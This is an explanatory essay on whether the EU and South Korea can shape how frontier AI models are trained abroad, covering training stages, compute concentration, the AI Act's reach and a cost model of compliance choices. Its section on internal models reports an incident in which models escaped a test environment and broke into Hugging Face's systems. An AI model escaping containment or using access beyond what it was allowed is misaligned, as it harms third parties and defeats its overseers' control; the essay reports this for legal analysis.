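# Can jurisdictions without frontier training capacity shape how frontier models are built?

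## What frontier training involves, who can do it, and which rules are at issue

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China train nearly all such models, and people almost everywhere use them. Most governments can therefore regulate the sale and use of frontier models at home, but the companies, chips and staff behind the models are mainly subject to other countries' laws. Some of these governments have passed laws anyway, the European Union most of all, and some of their rules cover how developers build models as well as how they sell them. Whether such rules change how models are built depends a good deal on which step they affect, because a developer can redo some steps in an afternoon while others take months.

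### How a developer makes and sells a model

Developers begin by gathering text, code, images and sound from the public web, books, archives, licensing deals, their own users and, increasingly, other models that generate synthetic examples. They then remove duplicates and junk, filter out material they do not want the model to learn, and decide how much of each language and subject to include. These choices are easy to change before training. Leaving out a website, for example, may mean adding one line to a list. Removing a source after training is harder, because what the model learned from it is spread across billions of numbers rather than stored in a file that someone could delete. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that suppress particular knowledge, but the only sure way to remove a source is to train again without it.

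Pretraining, the first and most expensive training stage, turns the data into a model. The software predicts the next fragment of a text, compares the prediction with the real fragment, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, known as weights. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, using many thousands of chips at once. The developer has to choose the model's size, design and mix of data before the run starts, and may discover a mistake in any of them only near the end. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing resources, found that training time for frontier language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs would not make economic sense.

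The cost of a run is harder to establish, since companies seldom disclose it. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million in 2024, roughly a tenth of what the company spent that year on computing for research and development. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. For two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of that spending. Three companies make a small sample, and the MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model. Still, the pattern matters for regulation, because a developer that has to repeat its final run does not have to repeat the earlier exploration, so the repeat costs much less than the company's research budget would suggest. The delay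 probably hurts the developer more than the expense, because competitors release new models in the meantime.

The sums have grown quickly since then. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

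After pretraining, a model can continue a text, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers teach it to do so in post-training, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score its answers and the software adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. Developers decide most of what users notice at this stage, including the model's tone, what it refuses, how it treats contested subjects and how long it persists on a task. They can repeat post-training on the same pretrained model in days or weeks, and usually do so several times before pretraining a successor. Post-training can still be expensive, because developers have put more and more computing into reinforcement learning. The estimates by Denain and Wu combine pretraining and post-training, so they do not show how much each costs.

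Testing overlaps with post-training. Staff, and sometimes outside experts, check what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone break into a computer network, and how it behaves under pressure. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to use. Testing does not itself change the model's weights. It costs much less than training, unless it reveals a problem serious enough to require more training.

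The developer then builds deployment controls around the finished model, such as filters that screen questions and answers, hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation, age checks, and limits on who may use which feature. Engineers can change these within hours or days and set them differently for each country. Restricting a model, feature or behaviour by the user's location is called geofencing.

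The last stage is release, when the developer chooses which countries and customers get the model, at what price and in what form. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can replace or withdraw it at any time, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot take them back or make users keep its filters on.

A developer will therefore tend to comply with a new rule at the latest stage that satisfies the regulator. It won't change post-training if a filter is enough, or repeat a pretraining run if post-training is enough. A rule can still affect the early stages if it requires something that no later fix can supply, such as the absence of a certain kind of data, or if it comes in time for the next model, when the developer can change the data without repeating a pretraining run.

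### Where frontier training capacity lies

Frontier training capacity means the chips, power, money, staff and companies needed to train a frontier model within a jurisdiction. Chips are the easiest of these to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. A Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's release, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

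The largest sites are even more concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks three American sites at the top: New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts; Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946; and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws around 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimated its figures from satellite images, permits and company statements, and reckons that about four in five are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. One of China's largest sites, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), runs on 170 megawatts and has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for comparing AI hardware. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, so even a large error in the estimates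 would leave a wide gap.

Cost is part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which would put a site the size of New Carlisle at around $45 billion. But even a government with that much to spend could not build such a site quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that the wait for a power supply affects them more than electricity prices or tax breaks do. A one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Germany, which has the longest waits, ranked last.

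The same work reports that Europe's publicly known major AI data centres together appear to hold less computing power than New Carlisle. Italy, South Korea and Australia had no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, counts more broadly. It includes sites from 10 megawatts upwards and projects that companies have only announced, and arrives at about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031. Yet it puts Europe's share of world computing power at roughly 5% today and only slightly above 5% in 2031, because other regions are building too. If that is roughly right, European governments will be regulating models trained elsewhere for years.

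The number of chips in a territory is an imperfect guide to how much frontier training happens there. Many chips run existing models for customers instead of training new ones, and Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power does not go to the top developers. A more direct measure is the total computing power used to train particular models. Dror Poleg calculated this for frontier models in Epoch AI's database, splitting multinational models evenly between their countries, and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

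Training capacity is a matter of degree, and companies outside the United States and China do train models. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, counts 104 notable new language models from the United States and 62 from China in 2024 and 2025, against fewer than ten each from South Korea, Britain and the rest of Europe. Neither the EU nor Britain has a frontier developer under its sole control. The EU has Mistral, a Paris firm that builds its own general-purpose models, but they trail the leading American and Chinese ones. Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind, whose models are at the frontier, but Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns the company and controls its budget and chips.

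A company can be based in one country and do its work in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) records both locations across AI production, from materials to finished services. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of the recorded positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov think neither kind of link is enough to establish government control. The DeepMind case supports this. A British law could bind what researchers do in London, which gives Britain a real hold on the work, and more than Italy or Brazil has. But Alphabet could move the work, or the decisions about it, to California. Chip ownership raises a similar difficulty. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of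 2025, so a data centre in Europe may well have an American owner.

### Rules on deployment and rules on training

A government can impose legal duties on a model's training or on its deployment. A training-side rule applies because the training takes place on the government's territory or because the developer is based there. For instance, a state might require a licence for any training run above a certain size and send inspectors to the data centre. A deployment-side rule applies because somebody offers or uses the model in the territory, wherever the developer trained it. Jurisdictions without frontier training capacity depend almost entirely on deployment-side rules.

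Training-side and deployment-side rules differ in what triggers the duty, but a deployment-side rule can still cover how a product is made. A country that makes no toys can ban the sale of toys with lead paint, and a foreign factory that wants to sell there has to consider its paint. Similarly, a deployment-side rule can impose duties concerning training data or safety testing, as the EU's AI Act does for models on the European market. But the importing country has no power to enter a foreign developer's premises. It can impose fines or exclude the developer from its market, and the developer can always choose to stay out of that market. Whether large markets can still set global standards, as the "Brussels Effect" theory holds for EU rules, depends on what separate versions and lost sales would cost the company.

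Four EU laws come up most often. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since 2018, requires anyone who handles the personal data of people in the EU to have a legal ground for doing so, with fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It directly affects training when a developer collects or reuses Europeans' data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the very largest platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct for a short list of dominant platform companies, called "gatekeepers". One rule bars gatekeepers from combining a user's personal data across their services without consent.

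The AI Act is the only one of the four written specifically for AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four risk levels for AI systems, the highest of which covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images for recognition databases. A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, the legal category that includes frontier models, and places its strictest duties on the most powerful of them.

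### A test of influence

Companies often announce changes for Europe, and regulators often claim credit for them. A rule has shaped the training of a model, rather than the paperwork or the product around it, only if four conditions all hold. Each condition comes with an invented case that fails it, to show why the condition is needed.

1. The developer changed something. (Failure: a new law tells a company to publish its safety procedures, and it writes down what it was already doing.)
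2. The developer made the change in training, and not only around the finished model. (Failure: a regulator objects to a chatbot's medical advice, and the company adds a filter.)
3. The change applies worldwide. (Failure: a company post-trains a stricter version for users in South Korea and serves the old one everywhere else.)
4. The rule caused the change. (Failure: a company drops a collection of pirated books a month after a European copyright rule takes effect, but it did so to settle a lawsuit in New York.)

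A case would pass if, for example, European law led a developer to exclude a category of health records that it would otherwise have included in its next model's pretraining data, and the developer sold that one model in every country.

The test is deliberately strict. A filter that protects only Italian teenagers may be worth having, and a published safety procedure lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments, but these are other kinds of influence. Testing is a borderline case under the second condition. A developer that adds a safety test because of a rule has changed its practice, but it has changed its training only if the results affect how it trains the model.

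The first and third conditions are usually the easier ones to check. Users notice when a feature is missing in France, but they cannot see what a developer left out of a pretraining run, and developers publish little about their data and less about their motives. The public record will therefore tend to show more geofencing than retraining, whatever the true proportions, and silence about a training run is only weak evidence that a rule did not affect it. Causation is hard to establish even with good access, since a European rule, an American lawsuit and a newspaper scandal may all encourage the same change within the same months. The best evidence is a company's own statement against its interest, or a difference between companies that a rule covers and similar ones that it does not.

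## How a rule about selling a model can apply to training done abroad

The AI Act affects training done abroad by setting conditions on sale. To sell a model to European customers, a company must have done certain things while making it. The GDPR and the DSA apply on other grounds.

### What the AI Act attaches to a sale

Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The European Commission says in its guidance that this includes providers based outside the EU. A provider is a company, person or public body that develops a model, or commissions one, and then places it on the market. "Placing on the market", an old term from EU product law, means making the model available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition doesn't depend on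 where the model was trained.

Article 53 requires the provider to write technical documentation covering the model's training methods, its main design choices, where the data came from and how it was selected, and how much computing power and energy the training took. The provider must have this ready for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. It must also give information about the model to companies that build on it, publish a summary of the training content, and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The EU intends the copyright requirement to cover training done abroad too.

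These duties apply when the model is sold, but a company has to start work on them earlier. If its engineers didn't record where a batch of text came from, its lawyers probably can't reconstruct the source nine months later. A developer that plans to sell in Europe therefore has to keep records while it gathers data and trains. This changes how it works only modestly, because it can document a bad choice of data as easily as a good one.

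Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The provider must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a legal memorandum from the safety lab Apollo Research, points out that under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice the risk work covers the model's whole life, including the time before it goes on sale. So a company that launches a model in the EU in June may have to account for decisions it made in January. But Article 55 lets the company choose how to reduce a risk, so it doesn't have to retrain the model if a filter reduces the risk enough.

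Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations, including those used for pretraining, post-training and generating synthetic data. That was a lot of computing when legislators agreed on the threshold in 2023, but it no longer is. The Horinger site in China, running at a third of its top speed, would exceed it in four or five days, and Colossus 2 would need about seven hours. Every frontier developer therefore trains models well above the threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

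A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Recital 112 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) explains that companies allocate chips well in advance, so they know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. A provider that plans to sell a model in Europe may therefore have to notify the Commission while still training it in another country.

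Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the EU market. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. The Office therefore has a contact inside the EU who holds the provider's documentation.

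### Data protection and platform law

The GDPR regulates the handling of personal data, not the sale of products. Under Article 3(1), it applies to any company that handles personal data in the context of the activities of an office in the Union, even if the computers are elsewhere. Most large American developers have such an office. Article 3(2) covers companies that have none, if they handle data about people in the Union in connection with either offering them goods or services or monitoring their behaviour there.

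Regulators decide whether a website counts as an offer to Europeans by looking for signs that the company wants European customers, such as prices in euros. Being accessible from Europe is not enough. A chatbot that accepts sign-ups from Italy easily meets this test, at least for its users' conversations. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that European law did not apply to it. The authority rejected this and ordered DeepSeek to stop handling Italian users' data.

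Training data is harder to fit under the offering test. Training is arguably connected with the offer, because the chatbot could not exist without it. But the developer may have scraped the blog of a retired teacher in Lyon who will never open an account, and it has not offered that teacher anything.

The GDPR's monitoring test can apply to a company that offers nothing in Europe. Regulators in France, Greece and the Netherlands, among others, relied on it against Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search tool from photographs on the public web. Clearview was profiling identifiable people, whereas a language model's developer collects text in bulk and usually has no interest in any particular author. If a court nonetheless accepted the comparison, the GDPR would cover the training of a model that its developer had never sold in Europe.

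The DSA covers online intermediary services, such as hosting, social networks and search engines, that are offered to people in the EU, wherever the provider has its headquarters. Neither a model nor a training run is such a service. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a class for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT. But the DSA does not regulate how developers build or train models, as Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues in an analysis summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). A smaller company that used the same model in its chatbot would have none of these duties. OpenAI might retrain a model to make ChatGPT less risky, but the DSA gives it no particular reason to prefer that to changing the product.

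### Models sold, posted online or built into other products

A Californian developer that trains a model in Texas may sell EU customers access through an interface to which their software sends requests. Although the model never leaves the United States, the developer has placed it on the EU market by supplying it for use there. It must meet the duties in Article 53 of the AI Act, and those in Article 55 if the model is above the threshold for systemic risk, and it must appoint a representative in the EU. The GDPR covers any personal data in the requests. The DSA probably does not apply to a bare interface for businesses, which neither hosts public content nor runs a search engine. The developer can avoid the AI Act entirely by refusing EU customers from the start, and this option gives companies most of their bargaining power.

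The regulator is in a weaker position when a company with no European office posts a model's weights online for anyone to download. The company has probably still placed the model on the market, since the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of doing so. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academic researchers who publish models alongside conference papers, on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may also be liable under the Act. Providers that use a genuinely free and open licence do not have to produce the technical documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk, so providers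 of the strongest open models have the full set of duties.

Whether anyone can enforce these duties against the company is a separate question. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, argues that offshore developers of open models face no meaningful consequences for ignoring EU rules. That seems right for a company with no staff, assets or paying customers in the EU, but it is probably too strong for one that also sells a hosted version there, because it could lose those sales.

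In the third case, an American model reaches Europe inside another company's product. Say a French firm sells hospitals a note-taking tool that runs on an American model. As the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*, a model and the system built on it can have different providers, and each provider has its own duties. The French firm is responsible for the tool, and the American developer is responsible for the model and its training.

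On the Commission's reading, the American developer still has a provider's duties if it sells the model only to a customer in New York and that customer takes it to Europe, unless the developer clearly ruled out distribution and use in the EU. If it did, the company that brought the model in takes over those duties. That company will struggle to perform them, because it knows little about how the developer chose and filtered the training data and cannot write the documentation without help. A clear exclusion in the licence therefore keeps a model out of the European market fairly well, and leaves the original developer with none of the provider's duties over its training.

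A French firm that trains the model further does not usually become a model provider. Under the Commission's rule of thumb, it becomes one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few customers of a frontier developer could afford that much computing power.

### A model used only inside its developer

Developers use many models for months before releasing them, and never release some at all. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI as reporting afterwards that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Nobody outside OpenAI could buy or download that model.

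The AI Act appears not to have applied to the cybersecurity evaluation, which was a form of testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or a system goes into service. According to Uuk's summary of its reporting, the New York Times found that this exclusion left enforcement over the breach unclear.

Andrš argues that the answer is too quick, because a model that a company never releases may still fall under the Act. Pistillo sets out the legal route to that conclusion in the most detail, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, take much the same one. It has four premises:

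1. A model that a company's staff put to work is part of an AI system.
2. By using that system, the company puts it "into service" in the Union.
3. A company that puts a system into service has, in law, also placed the model inside it on the market.
4. No exemption covers this kind of use.

If all four conditions hold, the company must meet the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model is large enough, even though it has never sold the model.

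It is hard to dispute that the model is part of a system. Under the Act, a system is a model plus the parts that let it take in information and act on its surroundings. The software that broke into Hugging Face could act on its surroundings. The European Commission considers that an AI agent, meaning a model set up to carry out tasks on its own, will typically count as a system. A model is also of little use inside a company until somebody gives it an interface, access to code and permission to run things.

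**The company puts the system into service in the Union.** Article 3(11) defines this as supplying a system for first use, to somebody else or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The words "for own use" are the strongest support in the text for Pistillo's position, since they would have little point if a company's own use never counted. The rest of the phrase is harder for Pistillo, who concedes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear. OpenAI would probably meet the definition if it gave its research model to staff in Dublin, but it is hard to see how the definition fits if only people in San Francisco used the model.

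Pistillo offers two ways around this. The Act also covers users of AI systems who are located in the Union, which would include a foreign developer's European staff. And it covers foreign companies when people in the Union use a system's output, for example when researchers in Paris work with results that an internal system produced in America. The attack on Hugging Face, which has staff in Paris, is a weaker example, because most people wouldn't call being hacked by a system using its output. Both routes have a weakness that Pistillo does not dwell on. They bind the providers and users of *systems*, whose duties are light unless the system does something like screening job applicants. The duties about training depend on placing the *model* on the market.

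The term "intended purpose" also matters, because testing whether a system can break into things is not the same as using it for what it was built to do. For the July incident, much therefore depends on the order of events. If OpenAI's researchers were already using the model in their daily work, it was in service before the evaluation began, and the exemption for earlier testing had ended. If the evaluation came first, Article 2(8) probably applies. The article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and these agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its environment to be closed.

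Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. The opposing reading relies on Article 2(1)(a), which covers systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but covers models only when a company places them on the market. The legislators used both phrases in one sentence and applied only one of them to models, which looks deliberate.

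A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo uses that rule elsewhere in the memorandum to reject a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the research exemption, and an opponent could use it against Recital 97. The reply would be that Recital 97 contradicts no article, because it only explains what "placing on the market" means. Pistillo also argues that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a company's weaker in-house tools and leave out its most capable ones. That would be strange, but legislation can produce strange results, and Pistillo acknowledges that the duties on models are in general a lighter version of those on systems.

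A more direct argument is that internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market, because a company that uses a model in its own business is using it commercially. The Commission's guidelines give this some support by listing a model used for internal processes among their examples. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves almost no difference between the Act's two triggers.

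Recital 97 of the AI Act contains an exception for models that a company uses purely for internal processes, where these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, includes a condition from the same recital that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. That condition would rule out the exception for models at OpenAI's scale. But the recital's next sentence excludes from the definition of a general-purpose model any model that a company uses solely for research, development and prototyping before placing it on the market, and Article 3(63) has a similar exclusion in binding text. A model outside that definition cannot be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk.

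Pistillo argues that using a model to do research differs from doing research on a model. On this reading, the exemption applies while the developer is researching the model, but ends once staff start using it as a tool. A separate exemption in Article 2(6), for systems and models that a company makes and uses solely for scientific research, does not cover this use either, because Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research differently. Pistillo draws the line by analogy with the EU's chemicals regulation, which is less strict about experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year than about work to scale up production. A small model that researchers train with a deliberate flaw, to study how the flaw behaves, would be exempt, but a model that speeds up the company's next training run would not.

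The analogy to chemicals law is ingenious but probably weak. As Pistillo notes, CERN's particle accelerator is enormous yet purely scientific, and the GDPR, which is closer to the AI Act than chemicals law is, describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

The argument is strongest for a model that staff in Europe, among others, have been using for months to write code and run experiments. It is weaker for a model still being evaluated, and OpenAI's research model may have been either. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office, but this did not amount to admitting that the internal model was in scope, since other models also took part. If any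 of those was on sale in the EU, the duty to report serious incidents would apply to it without relying on Recital 97.

The AI Office has since reportedly sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind formal requests for documents on how they test models for cybersecurity risks and what stops models from taking unsanctioned actions (Mondaq, *AI Round Up August 2026*, 2026). All three sell models in Europe, so the Office could ask for these documents without taking a position on models that companies use only internally.

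Even if a court accepted all four premises, Europe would still see little of the internal model. Kwon and Casper note that the Code of Practice requires detailed reports on individual models only when they are placed on the market, so for an internal model the AI Office would mainly receive the company's high-level safety framework and notice of serious incidents. This is in some tension with their own use of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing on the market, the detailed reports should be due as well. Either way, the company decides whether a change to the model is big enough to need a new assessment, and internal models can change every week. California's SB 53 is clearer because it names internal use. It requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks from that use and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. California can regulate what happens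 inside these companies because they are located in the state.

A rule that applies only when a model is offered for sale doesn't cover models a developer keeps internal. This matters for training because developers increasingly use internal models to build the next ones. Such a rule may let a government learn how a released model was built, but only after the company has already used the internal model to build it.

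### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Article 4 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, extends the law to conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market or users in South Korea, even without a sale. On paper, this is broader than the EU's trigger. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Seoul, a regulator there could have argued that the effects alone gave it jurisdiction, whether or not anyone had put anything into service.

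The duties are lighter, however, and most of them concern what users see, such as notices that a service runs on AI and labels on generated content. The two that concern training require companies whose AI serves "high-impact" purposes, such as medical care, hiring or lending, to be able to explain its results and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically feasible. A developer therefore has to know its data well enough to describe it, but does not have to change it.

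Article 32 of South Korea's law goes further for AI systems whose training took more than a set amount of computing. The government has set that threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, with room for further criteria on how advanced and how risky the system is. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle, set up a process for handling safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. "Life cycle" presumably includes training, so the ministry could ask which risks a developer checked for during it. Foreign companies above a certain size, such as those with a million daily users in South Korea, must appoint a local representative, much as in the EU. But the law has no equivalent of the EU's copyright policy or public summary of training content, and a foreign developer could meet all its duties without changing how it trains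 a model.

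## How a developer chooses between one model for all, a separate version, and staying out

When a law covers a model, its developer can follow the rule for every customer in the world, follow it only where it applies, or stop selling there. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) describe this as two decisions. The company decides whether to stay in the market and, if so, whether to sell one version of the product or two. They note that companies make both decisions at once in practice. A company that stays and sells one version applies the rule even in countries that never passed it. When the rule comes from the EU, this is the de facto Brussels Effect. In the de jure Brussels Effect, other governments copy the rule into their own law.

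### Bradford's five conditions

In 1995 David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, coined the term "California Effect" for the way American states with strict standards lead others to adopt similar ones. His main example was car emissions. In 1970 Congress let California set tougher limits than the rest of the country, and in 1990 it raised the national limits to California's level. In 1994 twelve eastern states asked to use California's newer limits.

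Companies can also spread a rule without help from legislators. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a Californian law that requires warnings on products containing chemicals linked to cancer. Shoppers in other states see the same warnings because labeling every box can be cheaper than working out which ones will end up in California.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, extended the idea to the EU in a 2012 article and a 2020 book, both called *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford argues that a rule spreads through companies when five conditions hold: the market is large, the regulator is capable, the rules are strict, the targets cannot move away, and the product is hard to divide into regional versions.

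Frontier developers have many users in Europe. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. That is about two in five residents and four times the DSA's threshold for very large services. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users worldwide in August 2026, according to Sacra's investor research profile *Anthropic*. These figures suggest that a little under a fifth of ChatGPT's users are in the EU. This estimate is rough because the EU figure omits people who never use search and the worldwide figure omits people who use ChatGPT less than once a week.

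Profit matters more to a developer than the number of users, and Europe's share of profit is harder to estimate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. If EU customers supplied a tenth of that, a share chosen for illustration, leaving the EU would have cost Anthropic about $1.7 billion of sales in three months. The lost profit would have been smaller, because Anthropic was short of chips and could have used the ones serving Europeans to serve other customers. It made an operating loss that quarter, and said one of the two main reasons was the $5 billion it spent renting computing at short notice and high prices.

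Market size gives a government power only over things that need access to its market. Bradford contrasts the EU's success in exporting product standards with its poor record of exporting human rights norms to North Africa and the Middle East. Models that developers use only internally are largely out of Europe's reach for a similar reason.

The second condition is a regulator that can write workable rules, detect breaches and punish them. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For Anthropic, which had sales of about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1 billion. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows fines of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

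The rule also has to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least one respect, or applying it worldwide would change nothing. The EU is stricter on training data, since few other governments require a public summary of training content. It is less clearly stricter on safety, because California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. A European duty to write one therefore adds less than it would have in 2023.

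Bradford's fourth condition is that the target of the rule cannot escape by moving. Individual customers rarely move for this reason. Siegmann and Anderljung compare them to diners, who do not emigrate when restaurants raise their prices. Business customers can move more easily. A multinational bank, for example, could presumably run some of its work from an office outside the EU. This matters a great deal because 74% of Anthropic's revenue comes from about 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year.

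A developer can also move its training, but the AI Act's duties depend on sale in the EU, so training in Texas doesn't remove them. Copyright may be an exception. In *AI regulation*, an article in *Theoretical Inquiries in Law*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold recall that Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where courts accepted its fair-use defence. EU copyright law did not cover the scanning because it took place abroad, although Europeans could use the result. The article treats it as an open question whether the AI Act's copyright duty closes that gap for training.

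The last condition, non-divisibility, means that making a separate version for one place costs more than giving everyone the compliant version. Apple met an EU rule requiring USB-C charging ports by putting them on every iPhone from the iPhone 15 onwards, although it could have kept its own connector outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung think separate versions of an AI product cost most when they require "early forking", which means changing something fundamental early in development and then maintaining two products. For frontier models, this condition varies much more from rule to rule than the other four.

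### The choice as a formula

Four quantities describe the developer's position when a jurisdiction introduces a rule:

- G is the cost of applying the rule everywhere, including any sales lost because the product is worse or slower.
- S is the cost of applying it in that jurisdiction alone.
- F is the cost of making and keeping a separate version.
- P is the profit lost by leaving the jurisdiction.

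One model for all costs the developer G, a separate version costs S + F, and staying out costs P. The developer chooses the cheapest option. If it stays in the market, it applies the rule worldwide when F, the cost of keeping two versions, is larger than G − S, the cost of extending the rule to customers whom the rule doesn't protect.

Take an invented example in which G is $200 million and S is $50 million. The table varies the other two quantities.

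| Cheapest way to meet the rule locally | F | P | G | S + F | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second pretraining run | $1bn | $2bn | $200m | $1.05bn | Follows the rule everywhere |
| A local filter | $10m | $2bn | $200m | $60m | Follows it only locally |
| A second pretraining run | $1bn | $100m | $200m | $1.05bn | Leaves |
| A local filter | $10m | $30m | $200m | $60m | Leaves |

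The first two rows have the same market and the same compliance cost. They differ only in whether a filter can satisfy the rule, which determines whether customers elsewhere notice anything. The third row is a medium-sized market. It would get a filter if it asked for one, because $60 million is less than $100 million, but it can't get different pretraining data. The market in the last row is too small to justify even a filter.

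The example also shows that a large market keeps the developer from leaving but does very little to make it apply a local filter worldwide. Suppose that $40 million of the cost is fixed, such as legal advice and new tests, and that the other $160 million falls evenly on the developer's customers, one in sixteen of whom live in the jurisdiction. The totals stay the same, and $10 million of the variable cost arises locally. If a filter satisfies the rule, the jurisdiction would need about 94% of the developer's customers before a worldwide filter became cheaper than a local one. If the rule requires different pretraining data, any market worth more than $200 million in profit is enough for the developer to change the model worldwide, which is a tenth of the market in the first row.

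A developer's profit and the variable cost of a rule both shrink with the number of customers, but the fixed cost doesn't. In a small market, the fixed cost alone can therefore exceed the profit at stake, as the $40 million does in the last row.

### How the stage of training changes the answer

Pretraining data is the hardest thing to vary between versions of a model. A developer that wants one model with a certain category of data and one without has to pretrain twice. The second run probably costs at least hundreds of millions of dollars, judging by Denain and Wu's estimates, and uses months of chip time that could have gone to a successor. If the rule arrives before pretraining starts, leaving the data out for everyone is often cheaper.

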